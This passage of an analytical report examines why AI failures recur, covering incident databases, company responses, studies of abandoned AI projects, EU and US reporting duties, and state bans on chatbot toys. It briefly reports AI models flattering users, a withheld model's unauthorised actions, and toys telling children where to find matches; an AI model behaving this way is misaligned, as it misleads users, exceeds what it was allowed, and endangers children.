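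A failure can return even after one company has thoroughly learned its lesson, because the demand remains and almost anybody can meet it. None of the five explanations quite covers this. Noé Campo built Seewa AI by himself in three weeks. By the time he spoke to the Bureau, the service had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month. Launch reviews at large companies don't affect someone like him, and neither do laws that apply only to large developers.

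### Without investigators

When an airliner crashes, specialists investigate and publish the causes, and other airlines and manufacturers can make changes. The AI Incident Database began as an attempt to do the same for AI. According to Richards and colleagues, it hasn't worked that way because the database depends on news reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake.

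The database's editors have tried to fill the gap since 2023 by recording official responses, in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledges an incident and ideally explains it. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one. Richards and colleagues found responses for 48 of the 962 incidents in the database. The editors may have missed some, and companies can fix faults without announcing it, but other developers can't learn from fixes they don't hear about.

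Richards and colleagues found no sign that incidents drew more responses when it was clear who was to blame. Many incidents in which a major technology company had both built and operated the system received little or no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known maker, mostly deepfakes. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. That is consistent with companies responding to whoever can harm them, but 48 cases from a database with uneven coverage can't establish it.

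Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for a much wider range of responses, including lawsuits, regulators' decisions and advice to users. They used language models to analyse 9,705 entries from three incident collections, each represented by one news article, and classified responses in 6,893. Some responses did not fit an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, so they added four categories, one of which is avoidance and denial. They argue that denial should not count as a weak form of repair, because it can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need. Meta's remark about a "manufactured" test seems to belong in this category.

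The study doesn't show which responses work, because Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone carried out an announced response or whether the failure came back. An article from the week of an incident also can't report what the company did a year later.

There is much more to learn from the few cases where investigators get involved. Public investigators examined the crash in Tempe, and a researcher, Carl Macrae, used reports about it to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. By contrast, when a mother took Character.AI's messages to her daughter to the police, they told her they could do nothing because there was no real person on the other end (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

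But investigation doesn't reliably prevent repeats. Feffer and colleagues' Tesla example comes from transport, which has the most thorough public investigations of any field that uses AI. The problem with the toys could be seen without an investigator, because PIRG had published its findings and any toymaker could have asked its own product where to find matches. Investigators would probably help most with failures whose causes lie inside a company, such as the instructions accidentally reintroduced into Grok.

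### Launches that never happened

In the visible cases, cost seems to explain more of the chain of failures involving children than ignorance does. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a launch that somebody stopped in time causes no incident.

Warnings about earlier failures can work even when most new failures come from teams that knew about them. Suppose 200 teams plan a chatbot for children. Of the 180 that know about earlier failures, 10% launch an unsafe product anyway, compared with half of the 20 that don't know. The informed teams are one-fifth as likely to fail, but they account for 18 of the 28 failures, or almost two-thirds. A critic who sees only the public failures might conclude that warnings are useless, because the 162 informed teams that fixed the problem or gave up are not among them.

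In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organisations abandon AI systems. Earlier research had mostly looked at systems already in use. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic work, journalism and industry reports, then collected real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, technical difficulties in development, organisational priorities, lack of resources, and legal concerns.

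The main finding is that companies abandon AI systems for various reasons, which often have nothing to do with ethics. A company may drop a system because it can't get the data, because the customer loses interest or because the lawyers are worried. So an outsider who counts every cancelled project as evidence of conscience will overestimate how often companies act on ethical concerns. The finding also suggests that people who want to prevent a kind of failure could try to make it expensive or legally risky, as well as arguing that it is wrong. Cancelling isn't always good, since some of the abandoned systems would have been useful.

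In September 2026 it became public that OpenAI had decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare visible example of a company stopping a launch. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI had learned from the flattery problem of April 2025, after which it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. But the reported concern this time was unauthorised actions, not flattery, so the company may have been responding to a new danger instead of applying an old lesson. Outsiders also don't know how many other models OpenAI has stopped, or how many it released despite similar doubts.

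One company's decision not to release a system may not keep a similar one off the market. If the complaint over Setzer's death is accurate about the chatbot that Google declined to release, Google's review worked, but the people who had built the chatbot left and founded Character.AI.

### Whether reporting duties have helped

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to report some failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for an incident involving a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

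These duties played no visible part in the children's cases. Parents, reporters and a consumer group found the problems and published them or passed them on, and Apple and Amazon then acted. The California and New York definitions would not cover a toy that explains how to light a match, because they concern catastrophic risks and a few other grave events involving frontier models. The European definition might cover serious harm to a child's health, but probably not a tester's conversation with a toy.

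Such tests are closer to near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely used system for doing so. Even for these tests, the line between a near miss and actual harm is unsettled. In the OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025), the monitor's explanation describes the harm from the toys as having already occurred, although the conversations were with researchers.

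Reporting also can't prevent repeat failures unless the next maker learns the cause. A confidential report may help a regulator punish one company while the others learn nothing from it. And if the third explanation is right, even publishing the cause will change little unless a maker loses something by ignoring it.

California and New York have taken the blunter approach of temporarily banning some toys. In September 2026 California enacted a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, and in November New York enacted a five-year one for toys meant for children aged 12 and younger. The bans don't require toymakers to learn anything, and they stop good toys as well as bad ones, but toymakers who obey them can't profit from repeating the failure. California's begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 22 February, so neither will be in force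 for Christmas 2026. Until the bans begin, keeping the toys off sale depends largely on shops, and Fairplay said in early December that eBay had not yet followed Amazon.
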